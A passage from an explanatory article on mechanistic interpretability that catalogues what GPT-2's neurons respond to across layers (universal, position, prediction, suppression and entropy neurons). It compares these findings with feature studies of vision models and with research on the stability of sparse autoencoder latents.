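3. **Write counterexamples.** Random text rarely contains a near miss, so write some: a lime, lemon-yellow paint, an unreliable car that someone calls a lemon. Also write ordinary sentences about lemons that differ from the top passages. For image models, an automated system called MAIA already works in this way, generating and editing pictures to test its own guesses, as Atkinson and Feucht describe.
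4. **Ablate the neuron.** Set its activation to its average and measure how the next-token probabilities change, both on texts about lemons and on others. Do the same with random neurons from the same layer, because any change to a layer has some effect.
5. **Repeat the procedure on an untrained model.** A GPT-2 with random weights has learned nothing about lemons, so any success there comes from the procedure or from the text itself. Chen cites a 2026 study by Heap and colleagues in which the usual scores failed to distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

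## What GPT-2's neurons respond to, from the first layer to the last

A neuron's behaviour may be an accident of one training run, but this is less likely if a neuron in a separately trained copy of the model behaves the same way. Gurnee and colleagues used this idea to choose which of GPT-2's neurons to catalogue. Most of their examples come from a retrained GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23.

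### How a neuron counts as universal

The researchers compared five retrained copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of the Pile. For every neuron in one copy, they searched all the layers of each of the other four for the best match.

With tens of thousands of candidates, some fairly high correlations will arise by chance, so they subtracted what the same search finds among random mixtures of neurons:

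excess correlation = average best correlation with neurons − average best correlation with random mixtures

A neuron is universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Suppose a neuron's best matches in the four other copies have correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.85, which average 0.85. If the best random mixtures average 0.3, the excess is 0.55 and the neuron is universal. A neuron with averages of 0.7 and 0.3 has an excess of 0.4, so it isn't universal, although it has a fairly close counterpart in every copy. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary.

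In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 neurons passed. A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had good matches in all of them, and the best match tended to be at a similar depth. This suggests that layers at similar depths have similar functions across the copies, even though most individual neurons differ.

Universal neurons also have strongly negative biases, so they are inactive on most tokens and occasionally very active, as we would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. For other neurons, by contrast, the values before GELU are roughly normally distributed.

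To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests, such as whether a token contains a digit or is a plural noun. Each test divides the tokens into those that pass and those that fail, and its score for a neuron is:

score = 1 − (average variance within the two groups ÷ overall variance)

Activations of 0, 0, 4 and 4 on four tokens, for example, have a variance of 4. If only the last two tokens pass the test, the activations don't vary within either group, so the score is 1. If the last three pass, the weighted average variance within the groups is 2.67, and the score falls to 0.33. Unlike GPT-4's scores for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, this measure doesn't depend on a language model's ability to predict activations.

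These are the main families, with the last two based on output weights:

| Kind of neuron | Example | Where most of them are in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Active on one letter, and less so on tokens that begin with it | First two layers |
| Position | Active at certain positions, whatever the text | Layers 0 to 2 |
| Previous token | Active if the token before contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
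| Syntax | Active on negation | No particular depth |
| Topic or context | Active on places in Canada | No depth given |
| Prediction | Raises the logits of years from 1700 to 2050 | Second half |
| Suppression | Lowers the logits of tokens with an opening parenthesis | The very end |

### Early layers: tokens, word pieces and positions

Single-token neurons were the most common type. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responded most strongly to that letter. Other neurons distinguished between uses of the same token, such as "an" as a separate word, at the start of "anagram" and in the middle of "gigantism". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that token embeddings may not contain all the information the model needs about a token, and that these neurons supply the rest.

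Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found similar neurons in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They counted a neuron as a token detector only if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations and it was active at least 95 per cent of the time when those tokens occurred. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

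More than 80 per cent of the token detectors suppress the tokens that activate them. The "school" neuron, for example, promotes plausible continuations such as " district", "girl" and "boy", but the tokens it suppresses most are variants of "school". Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model clearing away the current token to make room for the next one.

GPT-2 would also benefit from removing the current token's vector from the stream, because its shared input and output matrix would otherwise tend to make it repeat that token. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the GPT-2 neurons that are active most of the time have input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, so each neuron subtracts part of what it detects. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network, but they aren't universal, and the researchers list them among the results they can't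 fully explain.

Joining the pieces of a word requires attention as well as neurons. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic describe an early neuron that is active on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend", so it effectively responds to the word "Trending". Three other early neurons respond to " die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none responds to the English verb.

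These examples come from models that Anthropic designed to have readable neurons. They replace the GELU activation function with SoLU, which multiplies each value by its softmax weight within the layer. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). SoLU models with up to 40 layers performed as well as ordinary ones, and the share of neurons with an obvious theme rose from about 35 to 60 per cent. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding neurons in the early layers of ordinary models, despite considerable effort. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so it may have similar features without having a neuron for each one.

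Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to study how Llama2-7B combines the pieces of English words, and traced the process to layer 1. Attention first carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, through intermediate pieces if necessary. The MLP layer then combines that signal with the last piece's own embedding. Given early activations from one successful case and one failed case, a simple classifier ranked the success above the failure 94 to 97 per cent of the time. GPT-2 could use the same two steps, because its attention layers also come before its MLP layers, but it may not complete them at the same depth.

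The previous-token neurons in layers 4 to 6 show that GPT-2's neurons use information from neighbouring tokens. One is active roughly whenever the previous token contains a comma, whatever the current token is. In OPT, Voita and colleagues also found neurons that respond to specific sequences of two or three tokens, and larger models had more of them.

Position neurons respond to where a token is in the text, regardless of the words. To find them in OPT, Voita and colleagues measured how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is active. A neuron that is active half the time at every position scores 0, while one that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second scores 0.69 (with natural logarithms), far above their threshold of 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, which is about the size of GPT-2 small, ten such neurons divide up all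 2,048 positions between them, and none is redundant.

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar variety of position patterns in GPT-2. This surprised them because the model could have learned the same information directly in its position embeddings. Position neurons also fit poorly with the theory that an MLP layer is a memory that matches patterns of text with likely next words, because those in OPT match no pattern of text and their output weights don't seem to promote any meaningful set of words.

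### Middle layers: topics and contexts

The universal neurons of GPT-2 medium include separate ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. Another responds only to medical texts, such as abstracts from the PubMed database. Many respond to any text that isn't in English. Neurons like these are hard to find automatically because a program can't easily label every token by subject. Gurnee and colleagues relied on the names of the Pile's collections and on topics they labelled by hand, and they expect they missed many such neurons.

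Bills and colleagues also found context-sensitive neurons in GPT-2 XL, including one that responds to similes and one that responds to breaks in a pattern. A list of words could not describe the second, because the same token can continue a pattern in one text and break a pattern in another.

The case for placing abstract features in the middle layers comes mainly from Elhage and colleagues. One middle-layer neuron in their models responds to numbers only when they count people, so it would be active on "forty" in "forty passengers" but not in "forty miles". Some respond to any clause that describes music, and others help with reading the columns of a text table. The researchers call this ordering very preliminary. They chose the examples informally and did not measure how many neurons of each kind a layer contains.

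The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear. Syntax neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms appear throughout the network, even though we might expect it to process grammar before meaning. Gurnee and colleagues give no typical depth for topic neurons either. In their catalogue, the link between a neuron's depth and its type is therefore weakest in the middle of GPT-2.

### Late layers: raising and lowering particular words

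Neurons in later layers are easier to classify by what they do to the logits. Prediction neurons, such as the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large, raise the logits of a small set of related tokens and barely change the rest. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two. One raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that don't, so it helps determine whether the current word continues.

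Gurnee and colleagues could count these types without reading any word lists. In both prediction and suppression neurons, the effects on the logits have high kurtosis. The skew shows whether the extreme values are mostly positive (prediction) or negative (suppression). In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more common after about the halfway point, and the balance shifted suddenly towards suppression neurons close to the output.

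GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, which could have produced this pattern, so the researchers repeated the count on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same, which makes this the catalogue's best-supported claim about order.

GPT-2 raises the logits of some tokens and then lowers them again. Neurons that suppress years, for example, are active far more often when the next token really is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that prediction and suppression neurons form an ensemble in which individual neurons' errors partly cancel out. Suppose the prediction neurons have brought the probability of a year to 95 per cent, but a year follows only 80 per cent of the time in texts of this kind. Lowering the logits of all the years by about 1.6 would bring the probability down to 80 per cent, and a year would still be the most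 likely continuation.

Geva and colleagues had earlier found that MLP layers build predictions by promoting related words. This account adds that the late layers also build them by suppressing words. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) describes the same sequence as two stages, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. The gap between a model's provisional prediction at each layer and its final prediction began to close much faster at the depth where prediction neurons became common. In all 11 models studied, the MLP layers' outputs were largest in the final layers, where suppression neurons became more common. The paper proposes that the neurons effectively vote, but this is still a hypothesis.

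Some late neurons help spell out words. In one of Anthropic's SoLU models, a neuron in the last layer activates on "st" and promotes "rag", the next piece of "stragglers". Another activates on "n" and promotes "app", the next piece of "nappies". Elhage and colleagues think the model already represents the whole word and these neurons convert it back into tokens, the reverse of what early neurons do.

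### Neurons that adjust confidence or switch off attention heads

Neuron 945 in layer 23 of the retrained GPT-2 medium had some of the largest weights in the model, although the training procedure penalises large weights. This seemed contradictory because its output weights affected all the logits almost equally, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Gurnee and colleagues found that the neuron works through the final normalisation. It adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that has little direct effect on the logits. This increases the stream's standard deviation. The normalisation then divides by this larger standard deviation, which brings the logits closer together. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If the standard deviation doubles, the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities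 become 51, 31 and 19 per cent, so the model is less confident but the order stays the same.

The researchers call this an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. When they fixed its activation at increasingly high values, the entropy rose sharply, but the rank of the correct next token barely changed. Neuron 2882 in layer 22 has output weights that point in nearly the opposite direction, and it made the model's predictions more confident. GPT-2 small has an even clearer pair of opposing neurons.

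These experiments show what the neurons can do when someone sets their activations by hand, but not whether GPT-2 normally uses them to express uncertainty. Raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes made the model more confident, so the mechanism may be more complicated.

Other neurons affect attention heads. A head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute, and in GPT-2 it often attends to the marker at the start of the text, whose value vector is very short. In the median head of GPT-2 medium, the marker's contribution is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens. A head that puts 95 per cent of its attention on the marker therefore adds very little to the stream and is effectively switched off.

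Neuron 3594 in layer 4 seems to control how much one head in the next layer attends to the marker. Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's output from that head's input and left everything else unchanged. The head then attended less to the marker, and its output grew. So when the neuron is active, it helps keep the head switched off. The passages that activate the neuron most would probably not reveal this role on their own.

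### Context neurons in the first layer

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) reports that hundreds of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small's first layer respond to broad properties of the surrounding text. Such neurons are therefore not rare even in the first layer, so the layers don't progress neatly from tokens to context.

The paper found these neurons almost entirely from the weights. In the first layer, a head's score for an earlier token doesn't depend on that token's context, because no earlier layer has added anything to the residual stream. The softmax then divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all the tokens. For some heads, this sum is nearly constant for a given kind of text, so a single sample text is enough to estimate it. Each earlier token then adds a roughly fixed amount to the head's output, and several such heads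 together produce a linear summary of the preceding text. Comparing that summary with a neuron's input weights shows which preceding text would activate the neuron, even if the sample text doesn't activate it.

Suppose French tokens contribute 4 to a neuron's input and English tokens contribute −2, and the attention heads average evenly over the text. A passage that is 90 per cent French gives 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.4, and the neuron is strongly active. A passage that is 10 per cent French gives −1.4, and the neuron is almost inactive. One layer of attention is therefore enough to detect the language.

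A sum of this kind is enough to detect from a text's words that it is in French or about medicine, but not to determine whether "forty" refers to passengers or miles in a sentence that mentions both. So a neuron for numbers of people may need several layers. A neuron's depth in GPT-2 may therefore depend less on how much text it takes into account than on how much computation is needed to combine that text. Nobody has tested this directly on GPT-2's neurons.

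### Sentiment and stories

Two studies of GPT-2 small tested whether changes inside the model affect how it handles particular kinds of meaning. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, used activation patching to find where the model processes positive and negative language. Hatua copied activations, one layer at a time, from one sentence to another that differed only in a single word or short phrase. A classifier trained on the model's final layer then measured how far the apparent sentiment had changed.

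Swapping words such as "wonderful" and "horrible" had its strongest and most consistent effects in layers 0 to 3, in line with the single-token neurons. Negation, sarcasm and other effects of context did not peak in the middle layers, where Hatua had expected them to. The late layers, 8 to 11, accounted for 46 per cent of the total effect, the middle layers for 39 per cent and the early layers for 15 per cent. An exception was the kind of work under discussion, such as whether "haunting" describes a horror film or a romantic comedy, which had its largest effect in layer 2. This fits the finding that some first-layer neurons already respond to context.

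There are reasons not to rely heavily on the late peak. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream, later patches will tend to have larger effects whichever layers do the processing, because they carry everything that earlier layers have added. The classifier also takes its input from the final layer. Hatua reports that 13 of 15 kinds of context had their largest effects in layers 9 to 11, but also that about six or seven peaked in layers 0 to 2, which is hard to reconcile. Even at face value, the middle layers' share is 39 per cent, more than the third they would have if all 12 layers contributed equally. The study also patched whole layers, so its results don't show which neurons are responsible.

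In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to how story-like a text is. They had language models rate 13,530 short texts, from fairy tales to legal contracts, on whether each follows particular characters, presents a sequence of events and creates a world the reader can imagine. They then selected neurons whose average activation on a text had a rank correlation of at least 0.5 with the text's rating. In GPT-2 small, 2,534 neurons (6.9 per cent) met this standard.

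They then set all these neurons to zero and measured how much worse GPT-2 small became at predicting 394 other texts, which people had rated for how story-like they were. Its predictions worsened more on the more story-like texts, with a rank correlation of 0.84. When they set the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero instead, the correlation was −0.04.

The result shows that these neurons matter more for predicting stories, but not that each of them detects stories. Fairy tales contain more names, pronouns and past-tense verbs than contracts do, so a neuron for "he" or for the past tense could easily be among those selected. Switching off neurons that are more active on stories also, unsurprisingly, harms predictions more on stories. Liu and colleagues limit their causal claims to the group as a whole. They don't break the neurons down by layer, so the study gives no evidence for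 or against an ordering by depth.

It does suggest that a broad property of a text can involve thousands of neurons. If the proportion of universal neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 small is the same as in the retrained copy (4.16 per cent), the model has about 1,530 of them. Even if all of these were sensitive to stories, about 1,000 of the neurons that Liu and colleagues found would not be universal.

### The neurons outside the catalogue

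At least 95 per cent of the neurons in either size of GPT-2 failed the test for universality. The catalogue therefore lists types that recur, but doesn't measure what share of GPT-2's neurons belongs to each type. Gurnee and colleagues sorted only about one in 80 of GPT-2 medium's neurons into families.

Many of the 1,253 universal neurons seem to be near-duplicates, including 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, so they represent fewer than 1,253 distinct types. But very few have nearly identical weights. Neurons that look like duplicates on common inputs may differ on rarer ones, or they may make independent errors that average out.

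A neuron can also fail the test and still be interpretable. Elhage and colleagues took 300 random neurons from ordinary models and spent a minute or two on each, reading the passages that activated it most. They found a clear theme for about a third of the neurons, but later became more pessimistic about this measure because it covers only the highest activations.

Polysemantic neurons are especially likely to fail the test. Suppose a neuron in one copy responds to French and recipes, while its closest match in every other copy responds to French and football scores. If the three subjects are independent and contribute equally to the variation in activation, the neuron's correlation with each match is 0.5. Subtracting any positive baseline brings the excess below 0.5, so the neuron doesn't count as universal, even though every copy has learned to detect French. The test therefore favours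 neurons with one simple role, and the catalogue probably makes GPT-2 look simpler than it is.

The copies had the same architecture and training text, so neurons should be more likely to recur across them than across different models. Gurnee and colleagues see the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. They suggest repeating the comparison on learned directions.

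The neuron numbers in the catalogue apply to the retrained copies, and training with a different random seed puts different neurons in the same positions. There is no reason to expect neuron 945 in layer 23 of OpenAI's own GPT-2 medium to be an entropy neuron, so anyone looking for one would have to search that model's weights.

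## How the features compare with those of image models

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each unit takes its input from a small patch of the layer below. GPT-2 differs from it in both design and training data, and either could explain a difference between their neurons. Vision transformers help separate the two causes because they process image patches with much the same architecture as GPT-2. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi et al., 2022) mostly studies ViT-B/16, which has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small.

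### Readable and polysemantic neurons

Ghiasi and colleagues used gradient ascent to optimise images for several parts of the network. The images for MLP neurons were mostly easy to interpret. The image for one neuron in layer 5 looked like gravel, and the photograph that activated this neuron most showed a lizard on a gravel road. The neuron was active on the gravel but not on the lizard. For the keys, queries and values of the attention heads, the same procedure produced high-frequency noise.

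They attribute this to attention having to fit many concepts into 768 numbers, while the MLP layer has four times as many. The privileged basis could also explain it, since each MLP neuron has its own activation function and the keys, queries and values don't. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but both apply equally to GPT-2, so MLP neurons are a sensible place to look for readable units in both kinds of transformer.

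Both kinds of model also contain many polysemantic neurons. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) compared these neurons with "Rosetta neurons", which have a close counterpart in a separately trained model. In both language and image models, the Rosetta neurons were more selective, and the gap grew with model size.

Selectivity had to be measured differently for text and images. For language models, the measure was the kurtosis of a neuron's effects on the vocabulary, which is high if the neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. For image models, GPT-5.4 looked at the 20 images that activated a neuron most and judged whether a single visual feature explained them all. Kurtosis describes what a neuron promotes, while the image test describes what activates it, so we can't use them to say whether text or image neurons are easier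 to interpret. Also, the kurtosis results are for Pythia, OPT and Qwen models, not GPT-2.

GPT-5.4's judgements are informative. When asked which of ten new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. But it called fewer neurons readable when it saw more images of each, so the percentage of readable neurons depends on the set-up. It also depends on how broad a feature is allowed to be. Dravid and colleagues point out that a neuron that responds to cats and dogs has one meaning if we think of mammals and two if we think of species.

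One Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B, which has a counterpart in OPT, shows how selective the best neurons can be. The researchers ranked functions in six programming languages by how strongly each activated it. The top of the ranking matched the JavaScript functions almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 0.98. Another neuron that had also seemed to respond to JavaScript, but had no counterpart, scored only 0.09. The researchers chose the Rosetta neuron for its high activations on JavaScript, so it isn't typical.

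Text and image models may differ in where their readable neurons are. InceptionV1's clearest neurons are in its early layers, and some evidence from text models shows the same pattern. GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored worse for neurons in later layers, and the single-token neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium are mostly in the first two layers. However, Elhage and colleagues could interpret hardly any early neurons in ordinary language models. Selection may explain part of this conflict, because Gurnee and colleagues catalogued only neurons that recur across copies of GPT-2, so they could find clear examples even in a layer where most neurons are unreadable.

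### From simple to complex

The orders that researchers have described look like this:

| Depth | InceptionV1 | Vision transformers | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layers | Edges, then small textures | Colours, edges and textures | Single tokens and positions |
| Middle layers | Parts of objects, then wheels and houses | Parts of objects | Previous tokens, and in the second half words to promote |
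| Late layers | Animal snouts, candles, traffic lights | Whole objects | More words to promote |
| Very end | Collages that make no sense | Features spread over the whole image | Words to suppress |

Syntax and topic neurons are missing from the last column because the catalogue gives them no particular depth.

The order in which features appear across InceptionV1's layers follows partly from its design. If each layer of a convolutional network combines patches of 3 by 3 units from the layer before, a unit depends on a square of the image 3 pixels wide after one layer, 5 after two and 7 after three, so no early unit can detect a face. Real networks use larger patches and shrink the image as it passes through the layers, but the same limit applies to their early layers.

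*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) notes that a vision transformer's attention can combine information from the entire image even in the lowest layers. Yet the images optimised by Ghiasi and colleagues still progress from textures to parts to objects with depth. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) labelled neurons with concepts and found a similar order, with colours and patterns in early layers and objects in late ones. *Transformer and Mixer Features* reports that patterns also become more abstract with depth in MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention. In these networks, the order seems to come from training rather than from a limit on how much of the image early layers can take in.

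Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, report that the first embeddings in a vision transformer already carry rich semantic detail, unlike those in convolutional networks. This needn't contradict the other results, because a whole vector can contain information that no single neuron responds to.

GPT-2 resembles a vision transformer here, since its first attention layer can already use every earlier token. The order of its features across layers also starts with something local, the current token. The resemblance is weaker after that, because hundreds of neurons in GPT-2 small's first layer respond to broad properties of the preceding text, and syntax neurons appear throughout GPT-2 medium.

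Researchers have measured parts of this order from simple to complex in text models. Gurnee and colleagues counted families of neurons by layer, and Geva and colleagues had people label the patterns that activated neurons. Neither study scored every neuron in GPT-2 for complexity, so the order is still mostly a qualitative description.

One possible score is the number of tokens a neuron needs. We could take a passage that activates the neuron and find the fewest final tokens that keep at least 90 per cent of the activation. If the activation is 10 on the full passage, 2 on the last token alone and 9.5 on the last two, the neuron needs two tokens. We would have to replace the earlier tokens with neutral ones instead of deleting them, because GPT-2 treats the first position in a text unusually.

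Even this score could mislead, because the amount of text a neuron uses is not the same as the amount of computation it needs, as the neurons for French and for numbers of people suggest. In a convolutional network, both increase with depth, because each extra layer widens the area a unit depends on and adds a step of computation. In GPT-2, one can increase without the other, so its layers could be ordered by computation even if they are not ordered by how much text they use.

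### Why the last layers differ

An image classifier has to assign one category to a whole photograph. ViT-B/16 does this by adding an extra token to the patches and reading the category from that token alone after the last layer. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the network gathers most of the global information for this token at the very end. When they prevented the token from interacting with the patches until the last layer, accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 84.2 to 78.6 per cent.

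The last layer also spreads this information to every patch. When the researchers applied the final classifier to single patches, it chose the right category 75.8 per cent of the time on average and 80.2 per cent at the best position, although it had been trained only on the extra token. A shopping-cart neuron in this layer was active almost evenly across the image, unlike the gravel neuron in layer 5.

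GPT-2 can't pool its positions like this, because it has to make a different prediction at each one. In "The vet examined the dog", it has to predict "examined" at "vet" and "the" at "examined". If every position contained the same information after the last layer, GPT-2 would predict the same next token everywhere.

GPT-2's output also has to be much more specific than a topic. Representing that the passage is about animals helps it continue "The vet examined the", but it must still distinguish between the separate tokens " dog", " dogs", " Dog" and "dog". Its late neurons therefore relate to particular words, spaces and word pieces. An image classifier only has to output the category "dog", however the word is written.

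The difference in the final layers probably comes more from the task than from the use of text. A language model trained only to label reviews as positive or negative could pool information across positions, as an image classifier does, while an image model that generates pictures has to return to colours and edges. A layer-by-layer comparison of GPT-2 with an image generator would be a fairer test.

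### The same features in separately trained networks

In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features form across models and tasks. Good evidence supports this for a few families of image neurons. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found curve detectors in several vision models, along with neurons that respond where fine detail meets coarse detail. Some features also have counterparts in biological networks. But researchers first noticed these families because they were clear and easy to recognise, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary neuron recurs across models.

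In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared all the units in a layer. They trained four copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, at 58.65 to 58.84 per cent. The researchers matched each unit in one copy with the unit in the same layer of another copy whose activations correlated most highly with its own.

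In the first layer, these correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some units had an almost perfect counterpart and others had no close one. Across the five convolutional layers, matches were closest in the first and worst in the fourth.

Two networks may have learned the same things even if some of their units have no counterpart. Li and colleagues found that groups of units in two networks often span the same subspace but use different directions within it. Suppose two independent features, x and y, vary equally. One network has neurons for x and y, while the other has neurons for (x + y) / √2 and (x − y) / √2. Each neuron's best correlation with a neuron in the other network is only 0.71, although the two networks contain exactly the same information. If random mixtures reached 0.3, the excess would be 0.41, too low for any of these neurons to count as universal in the GPT-2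 study.

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), an earlier paper by some of the 2026 study's researchers, looked for units shared by much more varied image models, including classifiers, models trained without labels and image generators. It matched recognition models to a generator using 1,600 generated images, then merged units that seemed to express the same concept. This typically left about 50 concepts, such as heads, hands, contours and shading. The generator could also draw pictures for a shared unit, and these showed that one such unit responded to the colour red, not to hats.

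These results may seem more impressive than the 1 to 5 per cent of universal neurons in GPT-2, but the studies counted different things:

| Networks compared | What counted as a match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies of AlexNet | The best correlation in the same layer, however high or low | Correlations from nearly 1 to about 0.3 in the first layer |
| Recognition models and an image generator | Two units among each other's five closest matches | About 50 shared concepts |
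| Five copies of GPT-2 | An average correlation more than 0.5 above that of random mixtures, from any layer | 1.23 per cent of neurons in the medium version, 4.16 per cent in the small one |

Fifty concepts can't be turned into a comparable percentage, because each may involve several units and the search covers only concepts that vary within a set of images. A percentage for AlexNet would require a cut-off like the one for GPT-2. The copies of GPT-2 differed only in their random seeds, so its low figure doesn't come from comparing unlike models. The evidence on image models is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues cite some studies that found very little similarity between networks with different starting weights, and others that connected parts of two networks through a linear map with hardly any loss.

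### One matching method for text and images

The 2026 study by Dravid and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison because it used the same rule to match neurons in both kinds of model. The researchers ran two models on the same inputs, either about 10 million tokens of the Pile or 50,000 generated images, and calculated the correlation between every pair of neurons. They kept a pair only if each neuron was the other's closest match. Because different language models split words differently, the researchers averaged activations for text over the shortest stretches between token boundaries that both models shared.

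In both kinds of model, larger networks had more Rosetta neurons but a smaller share of them:

number of Rosetta neurons = constant × (total neurons)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both text and images. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share of all neurons would fall to about 40 per cent of what it was. The rule alone didn't create this trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily. When the researchers shuffled one model's activations so that the inputs no longer lined up, only 20 to 100 matches remained.

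They explain the trend through superposition. Some features help a network's predictions much more than others, and the network has limited capacity to keep each one separate in its own neuron. If features are ranked by importance and importance falls as a power β of the rank, the best way to divide the capacity is:

isolation of feature r = (cut-off rank / r)^β − 1

Isolation compares how much of a neuron's activity comes from the feature with how much comes from everything else. Features beyond the cut-off rank have no isolation and stay mixed together. If β = 2 and the cut-off is 12, the sixth feature has an isolation of (12 / 6)² − 1 = 3. If a match requires an isolation of at least 3, six features qualify. With roughly four times as many neurons, the cut-off doubles to 24 and twelve features qualify, so the number of shared neurons also doubles. The original six become more isolated,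 with the sixth rising from 3 to 15.

This accounts for both the falling share and the growing selectivity. However, the researchers assumed the power law for importance and did not measure it in text or photographs. The close fit for GPT-2 is also limited evidence for the formula, because the curve has only three points, at 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and three rising points often lie close to a smooth curve. One image model, DINOv3, showed no clear trend. The researchers suspect this is because its training constrains its intermediate layers in a way its predecessor's did not.

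The result helps answer a question that Gurnee and colleagues left open, whether larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, but it doesn't fully explain their figures. GPT-2 medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT-2 small, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would reduce the share from 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small to between 2.5 and 3.1 per cent in GPT-2 medium. The actual share in GPT-2 medium was 1.23 per cent, and the number of universal neurons was lower too. The two studies define a match differently, but GPT-2 small still looks unusual.

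Text and image models share a pattern here in how many neurons recur, but the features themselves could be entirely different. The pattern also doesn't depend on a common order of layers. Rosetta neurons appeared at many depths in both Pythia and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and their distribution across layers was not consistent between model sizes.

### Whether latents recur

Comparing learned directions instead of neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues suggested, is difficult because a sparse autoencoder doesn't reliably find the same latents twice, even in one model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. They found that 30 per cent of the latents were the same in different runs.

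The language model and the training text were identical, so this variation comes from the autoencoder. If autoencoders trained on two copies of GPT-2 shared only 30 per cent of their latents, we could not conclude that the copies had learned different features, because two autoencoders trained on a single copy might share no more. Any comparison of latents between models should include this control.

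Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty and ReLU were more stable than those that keep only the k largest latents, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose found variation across several layers of three language models and concluded that latents are a useful way of dividing up activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point in its subtitle that similar functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

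Separate models may still have something in common below the level of neurons. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares whole feature spaces instead of single latents. The AlexNet copies showed that two networks can share a space while dividing it along different directions. Comparing spaces can detect that kind of agreement, but it can't show that a particular latent, such as one for "make sure", exists in both models.

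### Why curve detectors come in rotated copies

InceptionV1's curve detectors are nearly the same neuron repeated at different angles. This follows from a property of photographs. If we rotate a detector's weights and the image by the same angle, the dot product between them stays the same:

rotated weights · rotated image = weights · image

A curve detector for one orientation can be rotated to make an equally good detector for another. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so all of these rotated copies are useful. A convolutional network covers every position by design, but not every angle, so training has to produce the rotated copies.

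A GPT-2 equivalent of rotating an image would have to turn ordinary text into other ordinary text and affect many words in the same way. Changes to capital letters and spaces are the nearest candidates, since some neurons respond to one variant of a word and not to another. But a word like "on" has only four variants, with nothing between them, while an image can be rotated by any angle.

Having several related neurons is also not enough, because a fixed operation can turn the weights of one rotated curve detector into those of another. Suppose token embeddings had three dimensions, with " on" at (1, 0, 0), " On" at (1, 0, 1), " at" at (0, 1, 0) and " At" at (0, 1, 1). A neuron with input weights (1, 0, −1) and no bias would respond only to " on". Adding 2 to the last weight and setting the bias to −1 would make it respond only to " On". The same change would turn a neuron for " at" into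 one for " At", so changing the capitalisation would be like rotating a curve detector.

The catalogue sorts these neurons by what activates them, so it can't show whether GPT-2 has pairs of this kind, which depends on the model's weights. The alphabet neurons are also a family, but changing every "a" in a text to "b" doesn't leave ordinary English. Translation preserves meaning, and one of Anthropic's models had separate neurons for "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. However, the word has different meanings and grammar in these languages, so those neurons aren't copies of one detector either.

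Position neurons may be the closest match in form to the features of image models. In the smallest OPT model, different position neurons respond to different ranges of positions in a text, similar to how different curve detectors respond to different ranges of orientations. Position is one of the few properties of a text that has a natural order with many small steps. The resemblance is limited because position is only a count of tokens, while a curve's orientation is part of what the photograph shows.

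### What word order and the causal mask change

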